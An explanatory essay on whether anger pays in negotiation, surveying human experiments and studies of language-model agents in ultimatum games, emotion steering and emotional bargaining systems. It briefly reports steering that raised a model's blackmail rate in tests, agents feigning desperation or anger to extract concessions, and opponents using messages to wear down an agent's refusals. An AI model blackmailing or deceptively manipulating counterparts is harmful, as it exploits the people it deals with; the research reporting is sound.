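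In *Get Mad and Get More than Even*, Marwan Sinaceur and Larissa Tiedens (2006) instructed some negotiators to act angry in face-to-face talks. Their opponents conceded more, but only when those opponents had little to fall back on if the talks failed. For example, a seller who would take $400 for a laptop and has no other buyer loses $20 if an angry buyer offering $420 walks out. If someone else has already offered $450, the seller loses nothing by letting the angry buyer go.

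### When anger backfires

Many of these experiments measure how much people concede and give them little chance to walk away. Jeremy Yip and Martin Schweinsberg (2017), in *Infuriating Impasses*, gave people that option and found that they were more likely to walk away from an angry opponent, whom they tended to see as selfish, than from a calm one.

Whether anger pays depends on how many deals it destroys. Suppose a buyer and a seller can gain $100 between them from a laptop sale. A calm buyer gets $50 of this and fails to reach a deal 3 per cent of the time, which averages $48.50. If an angry buyer gets $60 whenever there is a deal, anger pays as long as fewer than about 19 per cent of negotiations fail. At 19 per cent, the angry buyer earns about the same as the calm one, but the seller's average drops from $48.50 to $32.40, and their combined gain falls by about $16.

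Opponents can also retaliate against anger without leaving the negotiation. Van Dijk, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008), in *A Social Functional Approach to Emotions in Bargaining*, studied proposers facing angry responders in ultimatum games. Anger could bring higher offers, but proposers were more inclined to mislead angry responders about the value of what they were dividing when they had the chance. When proposers had little to lose from a refusal, they offered angry responders less than happy ones. Proposers apparently gave way to anger because they were afraid of losing the deal.

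Wolfgang Steinel, Van Kleef and Fieke Harinck (2008) found that people concede when an opponent is angry about the offer but not when the anger is directed at them personally. This may explain why angry faces did not get higher offers in *Shall I Show My Emotions?* (Ferracci, Giuliani and colleagues, 2021), where 115 people each made offers to 48 photographed faces. The faces appeared before any offer, so their expressions could not be a reaction to one. On average, people offered angry faces 34.1 cents of an imaginary euro, neutral faces 34.6 cents and happy faces 35 cents.

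These differences are tiny, and no real money changed hands. Still, they go in the opposite direction from those in the film-clip experiment, where the angry face came with a specific demand. Ferracci and colleagues suggest that proposers were preemptively punishing people who looked uncooperative.

Anger does the most harm in disputes, where the two sides are already bound by a deal that has gone wrong. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,025 text conversations in which people played the buyer or seller of a basketball jersey. Buyers were told that the wrong jersey had arrived, while sellers were told that it matched the listing. They argued over a refund, an apology and the bad reviews they had posted about each other, and either side could walk away.

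Nineteen per cent of the disputes ended in impasse, compared with 3 per cent in an earlier collection of negotiations over campsite supplies. The rate was 33 per cent in the quarter of disputes where participants afterwards reported the most frustration, and 6 per cent in the quarter where they reported the least.

The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o, score the emotion in every message. Buyers started out angrier than sellers whether or not the dispute was settled. In disputes that ended in impasse, sellers responded angrily and both sides grew angrier. In settled disputes, sellers stayed calm and the buyers' anger faded. These sellers also expressed more compassion at the start.

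Nobody assigned the sellers to be calm or angry, so these figures don't prove that answering anger with anger causes impasses. A seller who faces an unreasonable buyer may be both angrier and less likely to settle. People who didn't reach a deal may also have remembered the conversation as more frustrating. But the two sides' tone diverged almost immediately after the first exchange, well before most of the failures, as one would expect if the replies made a difference.

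### Faking it

In all the experiments with scripted opponents, the anger was fake and the receivers didn't know it. *The Consequences of Faking Anger in Negotiations*, by Stéphane Côté, Ivona Hideg and Van Kleef (2013), examined what happens when the faking might show. It distinguished surface acting, in which people look angry without changing how they feel, from deep acting, in which they work themselves up until they feel angry.

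Surface acting, or showing anger without feeling it, made opponents demand more than they did when the negotiator showed no emotion, because they trusted the angry negotiator less. Deep acting, or trying to feel the anger, made them demand less, because the negotiator seemed tough. This supports Frank's view that a display of anger works when it is hard to fake, at least when people can see each other. It also suggests that negotiators who want the benefit must risk becoming angry, along with any loss of judgement that brings.

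Faked anger can also do damage after the deal is made. Rachel Campagna and three colleagues (2016) argued that experiments using a program or an actor to supply the anger miss its effect on the people involved. In four studies, reported in *Strategic Consequences of Emotional Misrepresentation in Negotiation*, negotiators who feigned anger gained little in the negotiation itself. Faking anger made both sides genuinely angry and reduced trust between them, which harmed both later dealings and the way the deal was carried out, an effect the researchers call "blowback". A program that sends angry messages need not become angry itself, but the person receiving them still can, and may then deliver late or refuse to do business again.

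De Melo and colleagues tested whether anger works on people who know it comes from a machine. They told 150 students that they would be negotiating with a computer. Each student sold a consignment of mobile phones and haggled over the price, the warranty and the length of the service contract. The best deal was worth 760 points, and more points meant a better chance of winning $100. The program made every student the same six offers.

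After the student's offers in rounds 1, 3 and 5, the program expressed anger, happiness or no emotion, either in typed text or through an animated face. The first angry message was "This is a ridiculous offer, it really pisses me off". On a seven-point scale, students rated the anger of the angry characters at about 5 and that of the neutral ones at just under 4, so they were willing to attribute anger to a computer, and to some extent even to the neutral version.

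Between their first and last offers, students lowered their demands by these average amounts:

| What the program expressed | Average drop in demand (points) | Students counted |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 151 | 41 |
| Nothing | 100 | 45 |
| Happiness | 48 | 40 |

The typed messages and the animated faces had similar effects. The gap between anger and happiness is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between anger and no emotion could be, since a gap that size would turn up about one time in six even if anger had no effect. So the experiment is stronger evidence that a machine's emotional tone influences people than that anger works better than showing no emotion.

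The researchers also left out 24 students who settled before round 6, as earlier studies had done, reasoning that they were probably not taking the negotiation seriously. This is questionable in a study of concessions, because some of them may have settled early under pressure from the program's anger. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when people can deal with someone else instead.

De Melo and colleagues warn against making an agent permanently angry, because people usually negotiate with the same parties again. They note that a designer might be tempted to do so if the agent met each person only once. In one study they describe, by Van Kleef and De Dreu, people kept conceding in a second negotiation to someone who had been angry only in the first, but they had no choice about taking part in the second.

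### What changes when the receiver is a machine

Some of the conditions that decide whether anger pays depend on what each side stands to lose. Others depend on how a human being reacts to being shouted at. The right-hand column below considers a receiver that is a program interested only in money:

| Condition | What anger does for people | Does it hold for a money-maximising program? |
|---|---|---|
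| The receiver has a poor alternative and would lose a lot from an impasse | Wins concessions | Yes, provided the program believes the threat |
| The receiver can easily get as much elsewhere | Wins little or drives the receiver away | Partly: the program leaves for a better deal but never out of annoyance |
| The demand is hard to believe and the anger seems sincere | Makes the demand more believable | Only if angry senders really do refuse more often |
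| The anger is directed at the person instead of the offer | Wins nothing or lowers offers | No, unless it predicts future conduct |
| The receiver answers anger with anger | Leads towards impasse | No |
| The receiver sees that the anger is fake | Loses trust and raises demands | Partly: the program may trust the sender less, but it doesn't resent the trick |

We can quantify the third condition using the ten-dollar game. A proposer should offer $4 only to a responder who is at least 40 per cent likely to refuse a lower offer. If 20 per cent of responders are resentful, and they are twice as likely as mild ones to send an angry message, the message raises the proposer's estimate from 20 to only 33 per cent. For it to reach 40 per cent, resentful responders would have to be about 2.7 times as likely as mild ones to send one.

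People don't appear to be this strict. The students gave more ground to an angry computer than to a happy one, even though they knew it was a computer. A calculating program would do the same only if it had found that opponents who send angry messages have higher limits. But most AI agents today run on models that learned from human writing, so they may have picked up some of the human reactions.

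## Do AI agents refuse unfair offers?

A perfectly calculating agent that cared only about money would accept one cent out of ten dollars if refusing meant getting nothing. But AI agents usually learn to bargain by trial and error or from human writing rather than by working backwards through the game, and both ways of learning can lead them to refuse offers they would do better to accept.

### Learning to refuse without anger

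Suppose two groups of simple programs repeatedly play the ultimatum game over $10. One group always proposes and the other always responds, and the programs in each group gradually switch to the strategies that have been earning the most. Each responder starts with a random minimum acceptable offer.

The proposers soon learn to avoid very low offers. A proposer who offers $2.25 keeps $7.75 if everyone accepts. Offering $1 leaves $9 when the responder accepts, but if 14 per cent of responders refuse, the proposer averages $7.74, so offering $2.25 is already slightly better.

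Responders learn to accept low offers much more slowly than proposers learn to stop making them. Refusing $1 costs a responder a dollar, but such offers become rare once most proposers have learned to offer more. If one proposer in a hundred still offers $1, a responder who insists on $2 earns only a cent less per game than one who accepts anything. With so little to gain from changing, responders keep their minimums, and proposers still have to meet them.

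Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, gave this explanation after simulating the game with a sum of 40 units. In their model, the share of players using a strategy changes at the rate

share × (the strategy's average payoff − the group's average payoff)

which is known as the replicator equation. When every offer and every minimum was equally common at the start, proposers settled on offering 9 units, a little over a fifth. The responders' minimums ended up spread between 1 and 9, but responders refused almost nothing, because nearly every offer was 9.

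A few careless proposers can wear down resentment in a population, and they might wear down these minimums too. Gale and colleagues tested this by having a small share of each group misread the game and choose at random:

| Proposers who misread the game | Responders who misread the game | Usual offer out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 3 |
| 1% | 1% | 7 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 |

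Refusers lose money because careless proposers keep making low offers, but careless responders keep adding new refusers. Gale and colleagues expect responders to be more careless, because players pay less attention when little is at stake, and a responder facing a tiny offer has little to lose. When they let the error rate depend on the stakes, the usual offer was 9 under all 16 settings they reported. They warn against relying much on the 20 per cent figure, which changes with the kind of mistakes responders make. They also expect play to reach the textbook outcome in the "ultralong run", after enough random shocks.

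Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, used even simpler learners. Each program keeps a number for every strategy, picks strategies in proportion to those numbers, and adds its earnings to the number for the strategy it just used. If a proposer demands 9 units out of 10 and the responder accepts, the proposer's number rises by 9 and the responder's by 1. Responders therefore learn very little from low offers. Only five of 100 runs with random starting points had the textbook demand of 9 as the most common one after 100,000 rounds. When the programs also slowly forgot old results, they did reach it, but usually much later. All five runs that Roth and Erev continued to a million rounds had reached it by then.

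The programs' starting point made a large difference. Roth and Erev had data from people in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States, who most often demanded half in the first round. By the tenth round, the most common demand was 60 per cent in Israel but still half in Slovenia and the United States. Programs that began with each country's early choices diverged in much the same way.

These learners only look back at what they have earned. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, instead used Q-learning, in which a program estimates what each action will earn now and in later rounds. Two programs played each other repeatedly, swapping roles every round. Each could offer, or insist on, 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the sum. Both usually settled on half when they learned slowly from each new result and gave future rewards a lot of weight.

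Such a program can gain by refusing a low offer. Turning down 30 per cent costs the responder 30 cents on the dollar once. If the proposer then switches to offering half, the responder gains 20 cents on each later offer, so two of them more than make up for the refusal. If the proposer doesn't give way, the responder goes back to accepting 30 per cent, and that split can also become permanent. Programs that quickly forgot past results or gave little weight to future gains mostly ended up with the low offer.

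*Decoding fairness* had its programs play 100 million rounds, always against the same partner, before measuring anything. A program that meets a stranger only once has no later rounds to make up for what it loses by refusing. If it still refuses a low offer, it must already have had the habit.

### What language models do with a low offer

Language models do have tendencies of their own. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) reports an early test of five GPT models. In one example, the prompt said that a Mr. Wagner offered a Ms. Huang $4 out of $10, and the model completed a sentence about whether she accepted. The test used 10,000 pairs of names and every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10.

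The largest model closely matched human behaviour. It nearly always predicted that people would accept offers of half or more, and rarely predicted that they would accept $1 or nothing. The smaller models' acceptance rates hardly changed with the offer. In the largest model's predictions, men accepted $2 from a woman 60 per cent of the time, while women accepted $2 from a man only 20 per cent of the time.

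Predicting what Ms. Huang would do is different from bargaining for an owner. Aher and colleagues also point out that the models had almost certainly seen descriptions of these experiments in training. They wrote new versions of three of their four experiments to get around this, but left the ultimatum game unchanged.

A better test changes the payoff for refusing. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) gave twelve models a fixed series of offers under two sets of payoffs. In the ordinary game, a model maximizing its payoff should accept every offer. In the other version, a refusal guarantees 40 points, so the model should refuse anything less.

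Only one of the twelve models set its minimum acceptable offer at the level the payoffs required. Two moved their minimum in the right direction but not far enough, and two moved it in the wrong direction. Three had no clear minimum. One of these three accepted every offer in both versions of the game, taking 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40 in all 540 games where it had that choice. Two other models refused nearly every offer in the ordinary game.

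The assumption that an AI agent accepts any offer above zero fits some models but is badly wrong about others. Even the models it fits may not be maximizing their payoff, since an agent doing that would turn down 10 points when it could get 40 elsewhere. An agent that accepts the 10 is more exploitable than a payoff-maximizing one, because its opponent doesn't have to match what it could get elsewhere.

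Another of the twelve models had a minimum acceptable offer only in the version where refusing guaranteed it 40 points, and it set that minimum at the level where people usually refuse. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* calls this "a memorised boundary". If that level is 25 points, an opponent who knows about it can offer 25, and the agent gives up 15 points by accepting.

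Models can also give in over time. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), 300 pairs of model agents played ten rounds, and the average offer fell from 40.0 to 26.9. Refusals rose to 19.0 per cent in round seven and then dropped to about 2 per cent. It looks as though the responders gave up before the proposers did. The paper treats this as similar to human play, but the models' average offer fell by about a third, while the most common offer in the four-country experiment fell by at most a fifth over ten rounds. The comparison is rough because the people in that experiment met a new opponent each round.

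### Paying to punish

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied a different way of giving up earnings to reject a split. An observer with 10 points watches one player divide 30 points with another, and can give up some of its own points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The number of points required varied from 0 to 9. The study compared 1,159 people with 4,068 agents running on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-R1.

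The models punished more often than people did. Based on the estimated odds, where people would punish half the time, o3-mini would do so 92 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 98 per cent. People punished more as the split became more unequal, while the models' rate jumped as soon as the split went from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high. The cost of punishing also affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

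Before deciding, participants rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt and how strongly. Models reported more negative feelings about unfair splits than people did, and for every model except GPT-3.5, these ratings predicted punishment better than people's ratings did. Liu and colleagues then ran a version without the question about feelings. Asking the question made both people and models more likely to punish, and the effect was larger in three of the four models than in people.

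Liu and colleagues consider this the first causal evidence that emotion guides moral decisions in language models. The experiment shows that asking the question changes the decision. But the model's answer becomes part of the text it then continues, and someone who reports strong displeasure in a text is more likely to act on it than to let the matter go. The model could be making its decision consistent with its answer without having felt anything before the question.

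The models' weak response to how many points they would give up is hard to interpret, because a language model has no use for the points. An observer who does nothing also keeps all 10 of its points, whereas a responder who refuses 14 points out of 30 loses all 14. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how often these models would refuse such an offer. It does suggest a risk for owners, since an agent that treats a 16–14 split much like a 20–10 split might reject a good deal over a point or two. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate steps before answering, responded more to how many points they would give up and behaved more like people. All four models are now old.

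### Copied, trained or felt?

The refusals could be copied from human writing, come from later training, or depend on something inside the model that works like an emotion.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced sadness and disgust in several open models, most of them small, to try to change how often they refused unfair offers. They chose these emotions because both had raised refusals in experiments on people. The pots ranged from $5 to $15, and the models faced all 47 whole-dollar offers that gave the responder at least $1 but less than half the pot. The researchers induced each emotion either by describing it in the prompt, an approach they trace to Mozikov and colleagues (2024), or by steering, which means adding a pattern of numbers associated with the emotion to the model's internal activity as it writes.

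Most models refused unfair offers more often when they were prompted or steered to be sad or disgusted. The main exception was one version of Olmo3, whose refusals rose less or fell. Prompted models reasoned calmly that someone with this feeling would refuse, while steered models wrote in an emotional tone. The ultimatum test didn't include anger, but in legal cases anger led Qwen3 to recommend harsher punishments.

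Tak and colleagues suspect that the results were so consistent because the ultimatum game is well known enough for the models' training data to include the effects of emotion on it. If so, the models have learned that sad people refuse more offers, just as the largest model in the 2023 test had learned how often people accept $2.

Later training also matters. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text but respond very differently to low offers. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes the ultimatum game in its comparison and, as its title indicates, finds a similar split between companies' models. Tak and colleagues also found that models which reason before answering tend to maximise expected gains in gambles unless told otherwise.

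Training can weaken a model's self-interest too. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3 to price everyday objects, it would sell for 5.17 on average but pay up to 7.89 to buy. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to buy it. The researchers suggest that training for helpfulness may have taught the model to name fair prices instead of prices that favour itself. Anyone who used such a model to trade would lose money both buying and selling.

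The best evidence of an internal state comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), in which the AI company Anthropic studied its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity on the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions, which left a distinctive pattern, or "vector", for each one. The vectors also became active on new texts that suggested an emotion without naming it.

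Sofroniew and colleagues then had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and ranked the activities with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Adding the "hostile" vector while the model read about an activity lowered its rating by an average of 303 points, and adding "blissful" raised it by 212. A 303-point drop would cut the model's chance of choosing an activity over an equally rated one from 50 to about 15 per cent. According to *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the rate of blackmail in Anthropic's tests from 22 to 72 per cent, while strengthening "calm" reduced it to zero.

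Sofroniew and colleagues say that these results don't show that the model feels anything. They argue that a model learning to predict human text benefits from representing emotions, because an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. When developers then train the model to play a helpful assistant, the assistant's behaviour draws on the same representations. Copying human text can therefore produce an internal state that affects what the model does.

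Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting mood in the model's activity. The vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and the model can look back at earlier passages to work out how a character felt. This matters for bargaining because an insulted person may still be angry the next day, but the model probably won't react to the insult if the owner deletes the message and starts a new conversation.

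People with access to a model's internals can also turn these states up or down. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* reports that this worked at every model size tested, starting from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). But Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* that strengthening an emotion further could reverse its effect on behaviour.

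### Does a habit of refusing deter anyone?

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several earlier studies as finding that models reject low offers unless explicitly instructed to act as purely rational maximisers. An owner can therefore remove these refusals with an instruction, without access to the model's internals. An opponent who knows this but can't see the agent's instructions has to guess whether the owner has given that one.

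Suppose 60 per cent of agents in the ten-dollar game run on models that refuse anything below $4 by default. If more than a third of their owners tell them to maximise money instead, the share of refusers falls below the 40 per cent needed to make a $4 offer worthwhile for proposers. Proposers then go back to offering a cent, and the owners who kept the default get no deal.

Few owners would deliberately stop their agents from refusing low offers. While the usual offer is $4, an agent that would refuse anything lower almost never has to, so its owner would gain almost nothing from the change. Minimums survived in Gale and colleagues' simulations because the pressure against them was similarly weak. But owners might remove the refusals by accident, because "Get me as much money as you can" is a natural instruction for a bargaining agent and is close to the one that makes models accept low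 offers.

An opponent may also be able to remove an agent's habit of refusing unfair offers, since it writes part of the text that the agent reads. If a description of sadness can make a model refuse more, a soothing message or a lecture on rational choice might make it refuse less. Tak and colleagues wrote the emotions into the prompts, so their experiment doesn't show whether an opponent could do this through its messages. They did find that reasoning can make models more susceptible to induced emotions, because the models find arguments for acting on them. Calming a model might also take less effort than calming a person, and an opponent can first try a thousand wordings on its own copy of the model.

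Human opponents might also take a machine's refusal less seriously. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) argues that such a refusal "lacks social meaning" because the machine isn't enforcing a norm. But a proposer who offers one cent and is refused still loses $9.99. An agent that habitually refuses low offers can therefore deter people as well as programs, provided they expect that neither its owner's instructions nor their own persuasion will make it accept.

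## Does simulated anger help one AI agent against another?

Whether telling an AI agent to sound angry earns its owner more money depends on how the other agent responds and on whether the instruction also changes the angry agent's own decisions. Among people, an angry tone can win concessions or end the talks. Between language models, it mostly ends the talks, at least when the angry model stays angry throughout.

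### Angry buyers and 350 products

In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had pairs of AI agents haggle over 350 real consumer products, with prices from $6 for a grocery item to $12.5 million for a property. The seller knew the wholesale cost and the buyer had a budget, and neither told the other. In each round the seller named a price, and the buyer accepted it, rejected it for good or carried on. Only the buyer could end the talks early. If it hadn't decided by the last round, there was no deal.

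Each agent's prompt gave it anger, fear, sadness, surprise, happiness or no emotion at all. An emotional prompt named the emotion, told the agent to show it throughout, and added a line of advice on how to bargain. The researchers ran every combination of buyer and seller emotion on five models, with two budgets and three repetitions, which makes 378,000 negotiations. These are the results by buyer emotion, averaged over everything else:

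| Buyer's emotion | Deal | Buyer rejected | Ran out of rounds | Average discount in deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.4% | 87.2% | 12.4% | 0% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 54.9% | 41.6% | 17.4% |
| Sadness | 6.4% | 59.1% | 34.5% | 10.0% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 55.7% | 31.2% | 8.0% |
| None | 15.3% | 56.9% | 27.7% | 8.6% |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 30.3% | 40.8% | 10.1% |

Angry buyers closed about one negotiation in 250. Sellers had no way to leave, and the angry buyers ended the talks by rejecting their offers after six rounds on average. Buyers without an emotion kept going for nearly eleven. The few deals that angry buyers closed brought no discount on average.

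Happy buyers closed the most deals and got a slightly better price than neutral ones. If every product cost $100, a hundred happy buyers would have saved roughly $290 in total, compared with roughly $130 for a hundred neutral buyers. Fearful buyers got the largest discounts but closed so few deals that a hundred of them would have saved only about $60.

Sellers cut their prices fastest for angry buyers. On Luca and colleagues' measure, the price fell by 12.7 per cent of the retail price per round, compared with 6.3 per cent for neutral buyers and 4.5 per cent for happy ones. I would not rely on this as evidence that anger puts pressure on the other side, because talks with angry buyers were very short, and a seller that makes its biggest cut early will have a larger average cut per round when talks are short. Multiplying the average cut per round by the average number of rounds suggests that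 angry buyers got a total cut only about 15 per cent larger than neutral buyers did.

Expensive properties also dominate the measure. When GPT-4o-mini played an angry buyer, the seller's price fell by an average of $238,000 a round. This average is a poor guide to how sellers treat angry buyers of inexpensive goods such as shampoo. Angry sellers cut prices faster than any other kind of seller, even though they were prompted to resist requests for discounts.

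### What an angry seller earns

A seller in this experiment could lose a deal only through the prices it named or the buyer's response to its messages, so the results for angry sellers are better evidence of how the other agent responds to anger. Angry sellers got higher prices, with an average markup over cost of 17.8 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for neutral sellers. But they closed 5.9 per cent of negotiations, while neutral sellers closed 12.3 per cent.

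Multiplying the deal rate by the markup gives about 0.011 for angry sellers and 0.016 for neutral ones. The table puts this in dollars for a product that costs the seller $100:

| Seller's emotion | Deals per 100 negotiations | Average markup | Earnings per 100 negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 18.0 | $10.70 | $193 |
| Happiness | 10.3 | $18.10 | $186 |
| None | 12.3 | $12.80 | $157 |
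| Sadness | 11.4 | $13.00 | $148 |
| Fear | 9.6 | $15.30 | $147 |
| Anger | 5.9 | $17.80 | $105 |

Angry sellers would have needed almost nine deals per hundred negotiations to earn as much as neutral ones. This estimate is rough because it multiplies two averages. It would be wrong if angry sellers closed deals mainly on products with unusually high or low margins.

Happy sellers got the same markup as angry ones and closed nearly twice as many deals, so sellers don't seem to have needed an angry tone to get a high price. Both markups may be due to the advice in the prompts, which told happy agents to cooperate "while aiming for strong margins" and angry ones to "resist aggressive discount requests".

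### Impossible deals and odd instructions

In half of the negotiations, no sensible deal existed. Suppose a product costs the seller $70 and retails at $100. The buyer's high budget was 120 per cent of the retail price, or $120, which leaves a surplus of $50. The low budget was 80 per cent of the seller's cost, or $56, so the buyer should refuse any price that covers the seller's cost. Luca and colleagues included the low-budget cases to see whether agents would recognise that no sensible deal existed, but the published deal rates average the two budgets.

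This makes every deal rate look too low. If all the deals came from the half of negotiations where a deal was possible, neutral buyers closed 31 per cent of possible deals, happy buyers 58 per cent and angry buyers still less than 1 per cent. The angry buyers therefore wasted almost all of the available surplus. Happy buyers may have made some of their extra deals when they should have refused, since buyers went over budget in up to 1.8 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model, and sellers sold below cost in up to 2.7 per cent.

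The anger prompt also tells the agent to be firm, advice that suits a seller better than a buyer, who is normally the one asking for the discount. To test whether this advice mattered, Luca and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the name of the emotion. Averaged across the sellers' emotions, angry buyers closed 0.4 per cent of negotiations, neutral buyers 15.2 per cent and happy buyers 28.9 per cent, almost exactly as before. The word "anger" was enough to make the agents reject nearly everything. But the researchers report only deal rates for this version, so the higher markup of angry sellers could still come from the advice.

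Both agents also ran on the same model in every negotiation, so we don't know how an angry agent would fare against a different company's model. The five models tested were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All are old by now, and a newer model might be better at sounding angry without giving up a good deal.

### Choosing when to be angry

People's anger usually varies during a negotiation, and an AI agent's simulated anger can too. Yunbo Long of the University of Cambridge and several collaborators have built systems that choose an emotion for each message. Their work builds on the 2024 paper that introduced NegotiationArena, a test bed for bargaining models. That paper reported that an agent could raise its payoff by 20 per cent against GPT-4 by pretending to be desperate.

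*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a method modelled on natural selection to develop emotional policies for AI buyers. Each policy is a table of 49 probabilities, giving the chance of moving from each of seven emotions to each of the seven in the next message. Before each message, the program draws an emotion from the table and adds a line such as "You feel angry" to the buyer's prompt. The method starts with random policies. In each of five generations, it has every policy negotiate, keeps the best, and produces new ones by combining and randomly altering the others.

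The score for a policy is zero if there is no deal. Otherwise it is

share of the possible saving ÷ (1 + log of the number of rounds)

Suppose a seller asks $500 for a bicycle that cost the seller $300, and settles for $400 after six rounds. The buyer saves half of the possible $200, so the score is 0.5 ÷ 2.79, or 0.18. The same price after twelve rounds would score 0.14.

Buyers that stayed angry or disgusted throughout often got better prices than buyers with no emotional prompt, but they risked more failed negotiations. The evolved policies got the best prices in all nine pairings of three models and closed nearly every deal. In one test, the average saving rose from 11 per cent of the asking price after one generation to 42 per cent after five.

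Sellers running on different models reacted to different emotions. GPT-5-mini sellers gave way to anger and disgust but not to sadness or fear, while DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers gave way more to sadness and fear. Gemini 2.5 Pro sellers hardly reacted to any constant emotion, though the evolved policies still got better prices from them. The researchers tested each policy against the same sellers it had evolved against, and the sellers did not adapt. The plain buyers used for comparison had no tuning, so some of the gain may come from five generations of trial and error rather than from emotion.

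In *EmoDebt* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the emotional agent is a creditor negotiating when a debt will be paid. It has the same kind of 49-number table, which starts from psychologists' estimates of how people's emotions change. The system uses a statistical model to pick the most promising small changes to the table, tries them in negotiations and updates the model with the results. The reward is higher for early payment and short talks, with a large fixed penalty if the negotiation fails.

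With GPT-5-mini on both sides, the learned table raised the share of talks that ended in agreement from 55.5 to 72.7 per cent. It also cut the average agreed payment period from nearly ten times the length the creditor wanted to less than four times. The improvement is harder to judge with GPT-4o-mini on both sides, because the paper gives the starting agreement rate as 68.2 per cent in one place and 88.2 per cent in another.

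Creditors using the learned tables seldom stayed angry for long. When a GPT-4o-mini creditor faced a GPT-5-mini debtor, it moved from anger to a neutral tone 78 per cent of the time, and from neutral to sadness 96 per cent of the time. All the tables tended to steer creditors away from disgust. Long and colleagues present the system as a defence against debtors who fake anger or distress, but the debtors in these tests had no emotional instructions.

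*EmoMAS* (Long, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested a negotiating system against opponents that applied pressure, played the victim or made threats. Before each message, the system takes advice from three sources. One looks up the current emotions in a payoff table, another learns from rewards during the talks, and the third is a language model that judges which emotion would be psychologically plausible. A coordinating program gives more weight to the sources that have been more reliable.

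The researchers set the payoffs in advance, giving both sides 4 points if both are joyful and 1 point if both are angry. The adviser never recommends answering anger with anger because of these payoffs.

When an opponent applied pressure in talks about scheduling surgery, the system reached a deal 50 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for an agent without emotional guidance. Against ordinary opponents, the system often made hardly any difference. In debt talks, for example, its average result was 14.8 per cent, compared with 14.5 per cent for the agent without guidance, a gap far smaller than the margins of error.

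### Does the emotion do the work?

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmoDistill*, come closest to separating emotion from ordinary practice. They argue that choosing anger is not enough, because an angry message may lack a believable refusal or a sensible counter-offer. Their system therefore learns which emotion to use and, separately, how to write the message.

They first recorded 8,000 negotiations in each of four settings, with an emotion drawn at random from 28 for every message. From these recordings, one program learned which emotions tended to lead to good results at each point in the talks. A small language model then learned to write by imitating the best quarter of the messages, and further training pushed it towards messages that another model had scored highly. The table shows the average result on 20 new cases per setting, where 100 means the agent got everything it wanted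 and a failed negotiation counts as zero:

| Setting | Large model, no emotion | Large model, random emotions | Large model, learned emotions | Small model, untrained | Small model, learned emotions and wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 5.0 | 40.6 | 63.6 | 8.8 | 72.2 |
| Disaster rescue | 15.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 37.9 | 30.0 |
| Hospital surgery | 35.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 40.3 | 45.0 |
| Student bedtime | 45.9 | 43.8 | 47.9 | 15.0 | 52.6 |

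Emotion seems to matter a lot in the debt talks, where even random emotions raised the large model's result from 5.0 to 40.6. But in the disaster and hospital settings, choosing emotions without training the wording made the large model do worse. In the disaster setting, the untrained small model did better than the fully trained one, but 20 cases are too few to be sure of that difference.

The researchers also trained the small model on the debt talks without emotions. This raised its result from 8.8 to 55.0, compared with 69.8 when it was trained the same way with emotions. So about three quarters of the improvement came from learning to negotiate, and the remaining gap is small enough to be chance. The gap was wider after the further training on scored messages, at 72.2 with emotions and 38.4 without. The version without emotions still got good terms when it closed a deal, but it reached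 a deal only half the time.

The hospital result of 0.0 is striking because the agent reached a deal every time. It never caused an impasse and never gained anything, which makes it about as exploitable as a bargainer can be. The reward may be partly responsible. An agent earns points for the opponent's concessions and loses points for its own, and these are worth at most about one point each over a whole negotiation. A deal then adds 2 points and a breakdown subtracts 2:

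| What the agent does | Concessions | Ending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up everything and makes a deal | −1 at worst | +2 | +1 or more |
| Refuses, after the opponent has conceded a lot | +1 at best | −2 | −1 or less |

Complete surrender therefore scores higher than any refusal. The rewards in EvoEmo and EmoDebt also make a failed negotiation the worst or nearly the worst outcome. An agent trained this way learns to sound emotional while preferring any deal to none, like the responder that accepts one cent.

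The system never follows its angry or sad messages with a refusal, but that is no handicap against an opponent that hasn't learned this. The full system scored 68.9 in debt talks against both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, neither of which it had faced in training, but only 13.3 against Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model. An opponent that had learned the pattern could hold its price, but none of the opponents in these experiments had the chance to learn it.

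### Warm agents and ruthless ones

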